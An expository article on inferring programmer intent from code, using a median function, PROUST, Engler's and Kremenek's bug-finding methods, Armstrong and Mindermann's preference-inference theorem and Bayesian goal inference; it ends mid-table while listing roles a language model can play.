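# Inferring a Programmer's Intent from Code with Large Language Models

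## Intent, behaviour and specification

Inferring a programmer's intent from code means working out what the programmer wanted the software to do, using the code and its surrounding context. Programmers do this whenever they read a colleague's work. Researchers have tried to automate it since at least the 1970s, and large language models now attempt it whenever someone asks them to repair a function or write tests for one. This is difficult because code determines only what the machine will do, and the same code can result from a slip, a forgotten case or a deliberate but unusual choice.

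*Intent* is what the programmer wanted the code to do, whether or not it does so. *Behaviour* is what the code does when it runs, including which outputs it produces for which inputs and where it crashes. A *specification* is an explicit statement of required behaviour, either in words (a comment, a manual, a homework assignment) or in a form that a machine can check. One checkable form is a *postcondition*, a condition that a function's output must satisfy. A sorting function's postcondition might be that the output contains the same elements as the input, in non-decreasing order. A specification is an attempt to write down the intent, so it can be incomplete or wrong, and much everyday code has no specification beyond a name and perhaps a one-line comment.

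### A median that may or may not be wrong

Here is a small function in the programming language Python:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts a list of numbers and returns the element at the halfway position. Python counts positions from zero, and `//` divides and rounds down, so for a list of five numbers the function returns the element at position 2, which is the third element and the median by any definition. For a list of four, it also returns the element at position 2, which is the upper of the two middle values. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3, whereas the textbook median is 2.5, the average of the two middle values.

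Perhaps the programmer wanted the textbook median and forgot about lists of even length. But they may have wanted the "upper median", which is always a value that occurs in the list. That matters if the values are shoe sizes, or if a later step has to look that element up. Python's standard library offers both versions, as `median` and `median_high`. The same code is therefore correct or faulty depending on which median the programmer wanted.

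Running the code cannot show which explanation is right. Both predict an output of 3 for the list above, and they agree on the output for every other list, because they differ only about which output the programmer wanted. To call the 3 wrong, a tester needs a *test oracle*, the part of a test that specifies the correct output, and the oracle has to come from somewhere other than the function's own output. In *PROUST*, a report on an early bug-finding system at Yale, Johnson and Soloway (1983) made the general point that "bugs are not properties of programs" but of the relationship between programs and intentions.

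### Three levels of intent

A programmer's intent can mean the purpose of the whole program, the required input-output behaviour of one function, or the reason for a single line. Suppose a hospital uses a program containing `median` to report typical waiting times. The program's purpose is to give managers an accurate idea of how long patients wait. The function's job is to return the median of a list of waiting times. The line `ordered = sorted(values)` sorts the list so that the element in the middle position is also the middle value.

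Code can be correct at one level and wrong at another. The sorting line works even if the function as a whole is faulty. The function could compute the median correctly and the program could still fail its purpose, if the managers needed to know how long the slowest-served tenth of patients waited. This matters when someone reports that a system "understood the intent" of some code, because a correct explanation of a line is weak evidence that the system understood the function, and weaker evidence that it understood the program.

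The levels also inform one another, so a careful reader looks beyond the function in question. In a program that publishes statistics, the textbook median is the natural guess for what `median` should compute. But if the program uses `median` to pick an element around which to split a list, the upper median is at least as natural a guess, because an average of two elements may not be in the list.

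### Prior, error model and posterior

A reader who guesses that the programmer wanted the textbook median is relying on experience of other code. One part of that guess is the *prior*, which is how probable each intention is before the reader considers the body of the code. It depends on how many people who write a function with this name in this sort of program want the textbook median, and how many want the upper one.

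The *error model* is the probability that a programmer with a given intention would write this code, whether correctly or by mistake. Someone who wants the upper median might well write exactly these three lines. Someone who wants the textbook median will usually add a branch for even lengths, but will sometimes forget it and is then likely to write the same three lines. The code is much less probable under other intentions. A programmer who wanted the largest value in the list, for example, would have to make a strange mistake to write it.

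The *posterior* is how probable each intention is once the reader has taken the code into account. It combines the prior with the error model: an intention scores well if programmers commonly have it and if having it would readily lead them to this code. (The next section works this through with numbers for the median.)

A *large language model* is one possible source of these judgements. It is a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next *token*. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in code, a symbol such as a bracket or an operator. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting the numbers little by little so that it assigns more probability to the token that comes next in the text. The text includes web pages, books and a great deal of public source code. That code comes with *identifiers*,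 the names that programmers chose for their variables, functions and classes, and with comments, documentation and discussions in which people report bugs and explain their repairs. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and, for coding models, to produce programs that pass tests. To write an answer, the model selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats.

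That procedure does not run the code, although a coding assistant can often do so as a separate step. A bare model's information about `median` therefore comes from regularities in how people name, write and describe such functions. This is roughly the experience needed to form a prior. It might also serve as a rough error model, because the training text contains many of other people's mistakes.

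### PROUST

The task is much older than large language models. *Understanding Lisp Programs Towards A Programmers Apprentice* (1974), an MIT working paper, had a chapter on the "teleology" of programs, meaning the purposes their parts serve, with sections on plans and "purpose links". In the early 1980s, Lewis Johnson and Elliot Soloway built PROUST at Yale to find bugs in beginners' Pascal programs that compiled but did not do what the assignment required. PROUST is a useful case to examine closely because they published both how it worked and its error counts.

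In an example from the 1983 report, students had to write a program that read in numbers until 99999 appeared and then reported their average. One student's loop contained the line `New := New + 1` where it should have read the next number. The program therefore read one number, counted upwards from it to 99999 and averaged everything on the way. Johnson and Soloway remark that in a correct program, a line like that almost certainly belongs to a counter. Here they attribute it to the student's mistaken belief that adding one to `New` would give the next input, just as adding one to `Count` gives the next integer. PROUST inferred that the line was meant to read the next number, although it actually added one to `New`, and its message to the student suggested a read statement.

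PROUST received the student's program together with a description of the assignment, which listed what the program had to achieve but not how. From the description it made a list of goals, such as "count the valid inputs". For each goal it looked up *plans*, which are standard ways of achieving the goal in code. The plan for a counter, for instance, sets a variable to zero before the loop and adds one to it inside the loop. PROUST then tentatively matched the student's variables to roles in the plan, determined where each piece of the plan should appear, and searched the program for it.

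Where the code and the plan differed, it tried rules that might explain the difference, covering both unusual but correct code and known mistakes. It could also try a different breakdown of the assignment into goals, since students solve the same problem in different ways. Among the remaining explanations, it preferred the one that required the fewest and least serious bugs.

Most of the testing used an exercise known as the Rainfall Problem. The student's program has to read daily rainfall figures until 99999 appears, reject negative ones, and print the number of valid days, the number of rainy days, the average and the maximum. Johnson and Soloway discuss a faulty solution whose central part, slightly shortened, looks like this:

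```pascal
IF Rain = 0 THEN
  Valid := Valid + 1
ELSE
  Rainy := Rainy + 1;
Sum := Sum + Rain;
...
Avg := Sum / Valid;
```

`Valid` counts only the dry days, so the average is wrong. The student may have meant `Valid` to count every valid day, with the counting step in both branches of the test, but left it out of one branch. Adding the missing line repairs the program. Alternatively, the student may have meant to count dry and rainy days separately and add the two counts afterwards, but never did the addition. In that case, `Valid` is used for two purposes, to count dry days in the loop and to represent all valid days in the last line.

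PROUST ranked a variable with two contradictory roles as an extremely severe bug, a missing plan as a moderately severe one, and the forgotten copy as a low-level slip, so it chose the forgotten copy as its explanation. The choice affects the student because each explanation comes with different advice. The ranking seems sensible, but it is a judgement about how beginners go wrong, and the fragment itself doesn't prove it right.

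PROUST's breakdowns into goals are candidate intentions at a level between the whole program and the single line. Its rules about mistakes, ranked by severity, serve as an error model, although a modern treatment would use probabilities instead of ranks and rules of thumb. PROUST also had the large advantage that the assignment supplied the program's purpose. A reader of `median` usually has no assignment and has to guess the function's purpose as well.

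Johnson and Soloway had reasons not to simply compare a program's outputs with the expected ones. Many different bugs can cause an endless loop, so observing the loop does not identify the bug. In *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors* (1984), they argued more generally that reasoning backwards from faulty behaviour fails because beginners' programs vary so much. They had also tried a simpler system, MENO, which compared programs with bug templates without regard to context, and by their own account it "failed miserably".

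### How well PROUST worked

The 1983 test used 206 student solutions to the Rainfall Problem. Each was the first version the student got to compile, chosen so that there would be plenty of bugs. PROUST gave a complete report on 137 of them (67%) and no report on the rest, because its designers preferred no advice to bad advice. Those 137 programs contained 444 bugs, of which PROUST identified 419 (94%). It also raised 32 false alarms, so about one in fourteen of the bugs it reported was not real.

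The 94% figure calls for some caution because it covers only the programs on which PROUST passed its own confidence check. The published table gives no bug count for the other 69, which were presumably harder. Still, PROUST detected most of its own failures and withheld those results, which was decent performance for 1983.

Braun, Bennett and colleagues (1989) give later figures in *Developing and Evaluating a Machine-Scorable, Constrained Constructed-Response Item*, a study for the Educational Testing Service that Soloway co-wrote. They report that by 1985 PROUST analysed 79% of programs completely, 17% partially and 4% not at all. MicroPROUST, a version a tenth of the size, reached only 42% on new solutions to a different exercise. Braun and colleagues thought that even 79% was probably too low for real examinations, and blamed the openness of the task, since there are a great many ways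 to write a program, right or wrong.

In a narrower task, more than 700 high-school students were asked to correct a finished program containing one or three planted bugs. This limited what they might plausibly write, which made their answers easier to analyse. With their knowledge unchanged, the two systems could now score between 82% and 97% of the answers, and they agreed closely with a human reader about which were correct. They did less well at naming the specific errors.

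PROUST's main drawback was that people had to write its knowledge by hand. They wrote the description of the assignment, the database of plans (including clumsy ones that no expert would use), the rules linking bugs to misconceptions, 15 transformation rules for unusual but legitimate code, and the heuristics for ranking explanations. Braun and colleagues say that the system had 15,000 lines of LISP code, and that the knowledge for the Rainfall Problem alone came from analyzing about 150 student programs.

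This did not transfer well. Sack and Bennett (1993), in their patent *Method and System for Interactive Computer Science Testing, Analysis and Feedback*, judged that PROUST had been convincingly shown to work on only one programming problem. Johnson got it to grade a second, but only off-line and after adding many special-purpose mechanisms. Sack and Bennett had a motive to stress this because they were patenting a competing system, but the amount of handwork in the original reports makes their criticism easy to believe.

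Johnson and Soloway also listed the kinds of programs that would always defeat their system. Some contain bugs too rare to be worth a rule, and some use plans that nobody had thought to put in the database. A model trained on a large share of the world's public code can plausibly handle both kinds, at least in part. More training data does not obviously help with the remaining programs, which are ambiguous and can be resolved only by asking the student what he or she meant.

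Omissions are a related difficulty, because a forgotten check leaves no text to interpret. *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is* (2015), which collected fresh student solutions at three institutions, found that failure to handle invalid or missing input accounted for most bugs. In the sample report that Johnson and Soloway printed, three of PROUST's eleven messages concern a missing check for whether any valid data had been entered. PROUST could produce them because its plans for this assignment included such a check. The median function also lacks a check for missing data. It crashes on an empty list, and its three lines don't show whether the programmer accepted that or never thought of it.

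### Where inferred intent is useful

The most direct use of inferred intent is finding bugs, which is what PROUST used it for. A tool or a person guesses what a function should do and looks for places where it does something else. One way is to write a *reference version*, a second implementation based on the inferred intent, and compare its results with the original's on many inputs. A textbook version of `median` will return a different result from the code above on every even-length list whose two middle values differ. Those differences are bugs only if the inference was right.

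Testers need to know a function's intent because every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the output is correct. A tester who believes the function should return a textbook median can write a *property-based test*, which states a general rule and searches many generated inputs for one that breaks it. For a textbook median, one such rule is that flipping the sign of every number in a list should flip the sign of the median. The function above breaks this rule because it returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and −2 for the list −1, −2, −3, −4. If the function is meant to return the upper median, both outputs are correct and the rule is wrong.

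A tester can also make the opposite mistake of running the function, seeing 3, and recording 3 as the expected answer. If the programmer wanted the textbook median, this is a *fault-enforcing test*, which passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody fixes the fault. Language models can also generate test oracles with this defect.

Code completion offers less evidence of the programmer's intent. When a programmer has typed only `def median(values):`, the assistant has no function body to examine and has to rely on the name, the surrounding file and how such functions are usually written. If it guesses wrong, the code may still run without errors and return the expected answer for every list of odd length.

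The programmers who wrote an old system have often left, and its maintainers need documentation that nobody wrote. They can recover some of it from the program's behaviour. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, recorded the values of variables while a program ran and inferred rules that appeared always to hold. They note that the accuracy of those rules depends on the quality and completeness of the test cases. Applied to `median`, the method could well yield the rule that the result is always an element of the list. That rule correctly describes the behaviour, but a maintainer would also want to know whether anyone intended it. In a system that has run for twenty years, even the author's intent may not settle what the function should do, since other programs may now depend on getting the upper value.

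## Weighing intentions against the code

The three lines of `median` fit two intentions, and a reader needs some way to decide how strongly to believe each. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, provides one. Let *i* stand for an intention, *x* for the body of the code, and *c* for its context, which includes the function's name, any description attached to it and the rest of the program. Then:

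P(i | x, c) ∝ P(i | c) · P(x | i, c)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left-hand side is the posterior, the first factor on the right is the prior, and the second is the error model. The reader multiplies the two factors for each candidate intention, then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

Programmers can write most functions in many ways, so the probability that one would type exactly these characters, including the variable name `ordered`, is tiny under every intention. Only the ratios between these probabilities affect the answer, so it is simpler to ignore spacing and naming and estimate how often a programmer with each intention would sort the list and return the element at the halfway position.

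### The median in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 90% of the programmers who write a function called `median` in this kind of program want the textbook median, and 10% want the upper median. Someone who wants the textbook median writes this code 5% of the time, by forgetting to handle lists of even length. Someone who wants the upper median writes it 80% of the time.

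| Intention | Prior | Probability of this code | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook median | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.36 |
| Upper median | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.64 |

The prior favoured the textbook median by 9 to 1, but the code is 16 times as probable under the upper median, so the upper median is now more probable, at 0.64 to 0.36. With only these two candidates, the code is faulty exactly when the programmer wanted the textbook median, so the probability of a bug is also 0.36. A tool that had to choose one intention would choose the upper median and be wrong in about a third of cases.

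The result depends heavily on how often people make the mistake. If only 1% of the programmers who want a textbook median forget the even case, the posterior probability of that intention drops to 0.10. If 20% forget, it rises to 0.69. The two intentions are equally probable at just under 9%. A beginner might plausibly forget one time in five, and the maintainer of a well-tested statistics library one time in a hundred, so the same three lines could be probably a bug in a homework submission but probably deliberate in the library.

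Context can outweigh all this. Python programmers often put a *docstring*, a short description in words, at the top of a function. Suppose this function's docstring mentions averaging the two middle values, and that a programmer who wants the textbook median is 50 times as likely to write such a docstring as one who wants something else. The posterior for the textbook median then rises from 0.36 to 0.97.

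That calculation assumes that writing the docstring has no effect on the chance of the mistake, which is doubtful. A programmer who has just described the averaging step is less likely to leave it out. If the docstring also cuts the mistake rate from 5% to 1%, the posterior is 0.85. Clues about intent often depend on each other like this, and a reader who multiplies them as if they were independent will be overconfident.

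The formula also assigns probability only to the candidate intentions the reader has considered. Perhaps every list in this program has five entries, and the programmer never had a view about even lengths. The table omits that possibility, so its probability is zero however well it fits the code.

### Engler's deviations from common practice

PROUST's designers built its error model by studying students' attempts at one exercise. An operating system has no assignment sheet and usually only one version of each function, but its millions of lines, written by mostly competent programmers, repeat many of the same patterns. Two projects at Stanford used that repetition as evidence of intent.

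In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for bugs in Linux and OpenBSD. Their main obstacle was that most of the rules the code was supposed to follow were unwritten. They therefore inferred the programmers' beliefs from the code and looked for places where those beliefs conflicted.

A single line of code can sometimes show what the programmer believed. Programs in C use *pointers*, variables that hold memory addresses. A null pointer holds no usable address, and following one typically crashes the program. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer called `card` was null and, if it was, printed an error message that included data stored at `card`. The check implies that the programmer thought `card` could be null there, but the message implies that it couldn't be. One of these beliefs must be wrong, and the checker can report the error without determining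 which. When it looked for this kind of contradiction in one release of Linux, the checker found 79 bugs and raised 26 false alarms.

Engler and colleagues call these *MUST beliefs*, because the programmer must hold them. Even these depend on a hardly controversial assumption about intent. Following a pointer implies that the programmer believes it is not null, "assuming they want safe code".

Other beliefs are only suggestions, which they call *MAY beliefs*. Their example involves a *lock*, which stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. A variable `a` is used four times, three of them while the program holds the lock. A variable `b` is used three times, only once with the lock held. The programmer may have intended the lock to protect `a`, `b`, both or neither. To compare such cases, Engler and colleagues used a z-statistic:

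z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here *n* is the number of times the code could have followed a rule, *e* is the number of times it did, and p₀ is the expected rate of compliance, typically 0.9. The statistic measures how far the observed rate is above or below the expected one, in units of the variation expected by chance. For the rule "the lock protects `a`", z is −1.0, and for `b` it is −3.3, so the unprotected use of `a` is the better candidate for a bug, though neither rule has much support. A rule that programmers follow 999 times out of 1,000 scores 10.4, and its one exception is worth checking. A rule followed in its only case scores just 0.3 despite its perfect record, because one case is little evidence.

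At first they chose a threshold, accepted every rule that scored above it, and reported all the violations together. A low threshold produced too many false alarms, and a high one left nothing interesting. Ranking the individual violations by the score of the rule they broke, then reading from the top until false alarms became too frequent, worked much better.

One of their checkers inferred which functions can fail, based on how often callers tested the result before using it. It found 195 bugs in Linux and OpenBSD, with 37 false positives. They generally inspected reports from the top of the ranking down, so those figures describe the most promising reports rather than all of the checker's output.

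The z-statistic has no separate prior for each rule, and it is not the posterior probability that the programmer intended the rule. But the method relies on a similar error model, which Engler and colleagues state as "Programmers are usually right." If most uses of a variable are correct, the most common usage reveals the rule and the exceptions are probably mistakes.

Counting how often a practice appears is weaker evidence of intent when code has been copied. In one case, programmers had pasted a faulty pattern, in which a function used a pointer before checking it, into twenty places. The contradiction between the use and the check exposed the fault, but counting alone would have made the copies look like twenty independent decisions in favour of the faulty practice. Counting also reveals little about a function like `median`, which may occur only once in a program.

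### Kremenek's factor graph

Five years later, Engler and other researchers combined the uncertain evidence in a single probability calculation. In *From Uncertainty to Belief*, Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues (2006) wanted to know which functions in a C program give the caller a resource it must later release, and which functions take over responsibility for releasing one. A tool with this information can detect when a program never releases a resource, or when it uses one after releasing it.

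Their small example opens a file with `fopen`, reads from it with `fread` and closes it with `fclose`. Any C programmer knows the roles of these functions, but the example treats them as unknown. `fopen` may or may not hand over a resource, and each of the other two may or may not release it, which makes eight possible specifications. Kremenek and colleagues score each one by multiplying four numbers:

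- 0.9 if the three lines contain no bug under that specification, and 0.1 if they do, from a rough guess that one place in ten has a bug
- 0.8 if `fopen` hands over a resource, and 0.2 if it doesn't
- 0.3 if `fread` releases the resource, and 0.7 if it doesn't
- 0.3 if `fclose` releases the resource, and 0.7 if it doesn't

The correct specification, in which `fopen` hands over the file and only `fclose` releases it, scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.151. Dividing by the total score of all eight specifications gives a probability of 0.483. The probabilities of the specifications in which `fclose` releases the resource add up to only about 0.52, so three lines of code leave a lot of doubt about its role.

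This calculation is the same kind as the one for `median`. The last three numbers act as priors on the functions' roles, and the first acts as a crude error model. Kremenek and colleagues call each number a *factor*. Factors don't have to be true probabilities, since only their ratios matter. A *factor graph* is a network that connects each factor to the functions it concerns, so evidence about one function can affect conclusions about another. If a different part of the program passes the result of `fdopen` to `fclose`, then evidence that `fclose` releases files also supports the view that `fdopen` hands them over.

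Under the second most probable specification, with probability 0.282, none of the three functions has anything to do with ownership, and the code is again free of bugs. With these factors, a hundred more snippets of the same form would not change the odds between the two leading specifications, which depend only on the priors. Kremenek and colleagues saw the same problem in whole programs. If a specification has no function ever handing over or releasing anything, the whole program is free of resource bugs, but the specification is useless.

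The researchers dealt with this by adding assumptions. In the full version, code that fits the pattern "acquire a resource, then release it at the end" gets a weight of 1.0, while code that involves no ownership gets 0.5. Each further snippet then doubles the odds in favour of the correct specification. These weights are reasonable given how people write C, but they came from the researchers, not from the program being analysed.

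The researchers tested the method on five programs without telling it any function's role in advance. On four of them, it classified 80–90% of the hand-checked roles correctly. It did less well on Linux, where programmers often depart from the simple pattern of acquiring and releasing. Small random changes to the weights barely affected the results, so the exact values were not critical. For one program, the method also found more than 40 relevant functions that a commercial bug-finding tool had missed.

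Adding ten suggestive name fragments, such as "alloc" and "get", raised the researchers' accuracy on XNU, the core of Mac OS X, from 81.2% to 89.1%. When they used names without the evidence from behaviour, accuracy was 22–33% lower overall.

The model could also assign a probability to a function fitting neither role, a "none of the above" option that the `median` table lacks. Linux programmers sometimes store an error code in a variable meant for a memory address, then call `IS_ERR_PTR` to test for it. That function caused so many apparent errors that the model assigned a probability of 0.99 to the ownership scheme not applying to it. The researchers learned from this result where their list of candidates was inadequate, and they changed the checker to recognise the idiom.

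### Why behaviour does not reveal both goals and mistakes

The tie between the two leading specifications is an example of a more general difficulty. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to work out both their goals and how they go wrong.

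In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a *reward function* R assigns a number to every action in every situation, based on how much the agent wants to take that action. A *policy* π records what the agent does in each situation. A *planner* p converts a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function together explain the agent if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching the agent for longer won't help.

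Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal, because the observer can always attribute a mismatch between the behaviour and the goal to bad planning.

The observer needs P(π | R), the probability of this behaviour given these goals. This is an average over all possible planners, weighted by each planner's probability, so it is undefined without those weights. The `median` calculation likewise couldn't be completed without the 5% and the 80%.

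The obvious reply is that a planner which ignores its goals is contrived, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They found that this preference does not help, because some absurd explanations are among the shortest. They call these *degenerate* pairs:

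| Planner and reward | What the agent wants | How the agent plans |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since every action has a reward of 0 | Behaves the same way whatever the reward |
| (p_g, R_π) | Exactly what it does, which earns 1, while any other action earns 0 | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anything except what it does, which earns −1 | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

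If a planner and reward explain the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward recovers the policy. That instruction is short, so the explanation can't be much shorter than a description of the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs needs only a description of the policy plus another short instruction, so all of them are close to the minimum length. A realistic explanation also has to describe how strong each human bias is and when it applies, which probably makes it longer.

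Changing the sign of both an agent's goal and its planning also leaves its behaviour unchanged. An agent that wants R and pursues it with ordinary human competence behaves the same as one that wants the exact opposite and plans perversely. The two descriptions are almost equally long, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their reverse.

These results differ in strength. The first theorem is certain and almost trivial. The results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language for measuring length, since someone could design a language that expresses the right answer in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, based mainly on the complexity and inconsistency of human judgements about rationality. The sign change doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify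 the right explanation.

### Does the theorem apply to source code?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about agents and their policies, so applying it to the intent behind a program is an inference, and the fit is imperfect. In the most direct translation, the reward is the programmer's intention, the planner is the programmer's way of turning intentions into code, and the policy is the finished program's behaviour.

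The degenerate pairs then have counterparts for `median`. Perhaps the programmer had no intention and would have written this function regardless. Perhaps they wanted exactly what it does, including returning 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and crashing on an empty list. Or they may have wanted any results except these and failed on every input.

Nobody would take the first or third specification seriously, but the second is a hazard. A tester produces it by running the function and recording the results as correct. Because it matches the function's behaviour exactly, it implies that the programmer made no mistakes and can never reveal a bug.

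The translation would be fairly close if a reader had only a compiled program to run. Source code offers more, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

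They then imagine two programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from her cards and the cards on the table, and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if the chance is *below* one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can tell which one would suggest that Alice wants money.

The same is true of `median`. If its body were the single line `return statistics.median_high(values)`, it would return the same value as the original for every non-empty list, but it would be very different evidence of the programmer's intent. Suppose one in a thousand programmers who want the textbook median would call `median_high` by mistake, and one in ten who want the upper median would call it on purpose (these figures are invented too). With the same prior as before, the posterior probability that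 the programmer wanted the textbook median is 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the original code.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that reading Alice's code works only if its names mean what they seem to mean. A sceptic could extend the theorem to the text as well, since choosing names and writing comments are also the programmer's actions. The sceptic could propose a programmer who always writes misleading comments, and no comment in the file would refute that. A more realistic problem is that a function may have kept its name after someone changed its purpose.

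The theorem seems to apply to source code in a weaker form. The text can separate intentions that fit the program's behaviour equally well, but only if the reader assumes that programmers usually choose names sincerely and write code that roughly suits their purpose. The code alone can't establish those assumptions, but they are mild and usually true of ordinary software. The theorem is therefore a reason to state one's error model rather than to give up on inferring intent.

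### Assumptions about how people go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar view about people in general. Humans constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. With enough of them, behaviour can again be informative about a person's goals.

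In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that people are *boundedly rational*, meaning that they try to plan sensibly but have limited time and attention. In their model, an agent searches for a plan until a randomly chosen budget runs out. It then follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The budget is seldom very large, and the search is partly random.

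This planner is the error model. The prior assigns equal probability to every possible goal. The program tracks many hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a plan so far, and gives more weight to those that match each new action.

One test takes place in a maze with three coloured gems, some locked doors, and keys that each work only once. In one sequence, the agent picks up a key and uses it on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can't reach the gem. Tan and colleagues' program still inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem, because using the key too early is a typical mistake for an agent that wants that gem and hasn't planned far enough ahead. A method that assumed agents always achieve their goals would have to rule out the blue gem. The programmer who writes a median function that only handles odd-length lists may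 also have failed to plan far enough ahead.

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such sequences, six of which involved detours or failures, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement. The correlation was only 0.51 for a standard method that treats mistakes as random noise in each action, even though that method was given the full sequences in advance. Eight people is a small sample, but the large gap suggests that the kind of error a method assumes matters as well as the amount.

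Tan and colleagues also tested the program on agents that planned differently from how it assumed. Three-quarters of the way through a sequence in the maze, its top guess was right 73% of the time when its settings matched those of the simulated agent, but 53% of the time when the agent gave up searching much sooner. In a task of stacking lettered blocks to spell words, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the simulated agent used a cruder estimate of its distance from the goal. The researchers attribute part of the loss to near-random behaviour, which is hard for any method to interpret. With five real people, the program was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks, although nobody knew how those people planned.

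These results are consistent with the theorem. A planner that ignores its goals still fits every sequence, and Tan and colleagues excluded it by assumption. Their experiments show that an approximate assumption can be good enough to recover goals from failed attempts. An important difference made their tasks easier than reading code: the program chose from a set of three to twenty possible goals, while someone inferring a programmer's intent has no such set. Programmers' mistakes are also more varied. Some, such as forgetting to handle lists of even length, resemble a search that stopped too early, but others, such as misunderstanding a library's documentation, do not.

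Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, studied situations described in words. They wrote 18 short accounts of a player on an obstacle course with trophies, and asked people which trophy the player wanted. Most of the courses also had locked doors and keys. A language model, GPT-3.5, translated each account into code describing the course, its rules and the player's actions. A separate program then weighed the possible goals using an explicit planner like the one Tan and colleagues used. The combination predicted people's answers better than language models that answered the question directly, although GPT-4 alone did moderately well, particularly on the simpler accounts. The comparison used models from 2023, so the size of the gap may not apply to current ones.

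This division of labour could also work for code. A language model might propose candidate intentions and supply the prior, as the next section describes, while a separate error model estimates how often programmers make particular slips. Building that error model for general software would require finding out how often people with different levels of experience make mistakes such as forgetting the even-length list.

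## How a language model supplies the prior

The worked example used a made-up prior for `median`, nine to one in favour of the textbook version. A language model might supply a better figure, because its training text contains many functions together with what people wrote about them. Extracting that figure is difficult, and most of the careful experiments have used number puzzles or statistical problems instead of ordinary programs.

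### Predictable code

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) argued that programming languages allow endless variety but that people mostly write simple, repetitive programs. If so, statistics about existing code should predict new code. For instance, most programmers will type `;i++)` after `for(i=0;i<10`.

They tested this with an *n-gram model*, which predicts each token from the few tokens before it. A three-gram model looks at the previous two tokens and counts how often each possible third token followed them in the training code. To measure how well the predictions worked, Hindle and colleagues used *cross-entropy*:

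H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ P(aₖ | a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of a text the model was not trained on. A low value means the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. A value of 3 bits is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. For English, the cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as the model used more of the preceding tokens. For ten Java projects, it was typically between 3 and 4 bits, and in some cases below 2.

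Java's much simpler grammar does not fully explain why it is more repetitive than English. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project, then tested it on unseen parts of that project and on nine other Java projects. The model always did worse on the other projects, although the grammar was the same, so some of the regularity came from patterns specific to each project. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) later found that Java remains more repetitive than English even after allowing for grammar in several ways.

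These measurements show that code predicts other code, but not that it predicts purpose, since Hindle and colleagues removed all the comments before counting. In a draft of their paper with a longer section on future work, they proposed treating English and code as two languages and learning to translate between them from matched pairs. The pairs could be a code change and its *commit message*, a note that the programmer attaches to the change, or a piece of code and the comment next to it. They would then use Bayes' theorem to find the most probable English for a given piece of code. They hoped this might reveal why programmers made changes as well as what they changed.

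The idea rests on an assumption that *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) calls the naturalness hypothesis, which begins, "Software is a form of human communication". Programmers write for colleagues as well as for the machine, so they leave clues in their code about what they wanted.

A large language model learns from such pairs without anyone matching them up. Suppose a training file contains the comment "average the two middle values if the length is even", followed by a branch that does so. The model can assign a higher probability to the tokens in the branch by using the comment. Training on many such examples adjusts the model so that a description raises the probability of the code that usually goes with it. When the description comes after the code, as in a discussion underneath a posted snippet, the model likewise learns to predict the code's purpose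 from the code. From enough bug reports, a model could learn that people who post a three-line median function are often told that it mishandles even-length lists.

The prior reflects what people have written in public. Homework exercises and tutorials probably make up a larger share of the `median` functions online than of those in use, and a hospital's internal software is mostly absent. Further training, to follow instructions or to write code that passes tests, also changes the probabilities. A high probability also doesn't mean that code is correct. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that language models assign lower probabilities to buggy code than to other code, which helps in finding rare mistakes. But common mistakes, such as forgetting that `median` must handle even-length lists differently, can still have a high probability.

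### Four ways to use the model

Someone who wants to infer intent can use a language model in four different roles, which need different inputs:

| Role | What the model receives | What it might return for `median` |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The name and the surrounding program, but not the body | 0.9 for the textbook median, 0.1 for the upper median |
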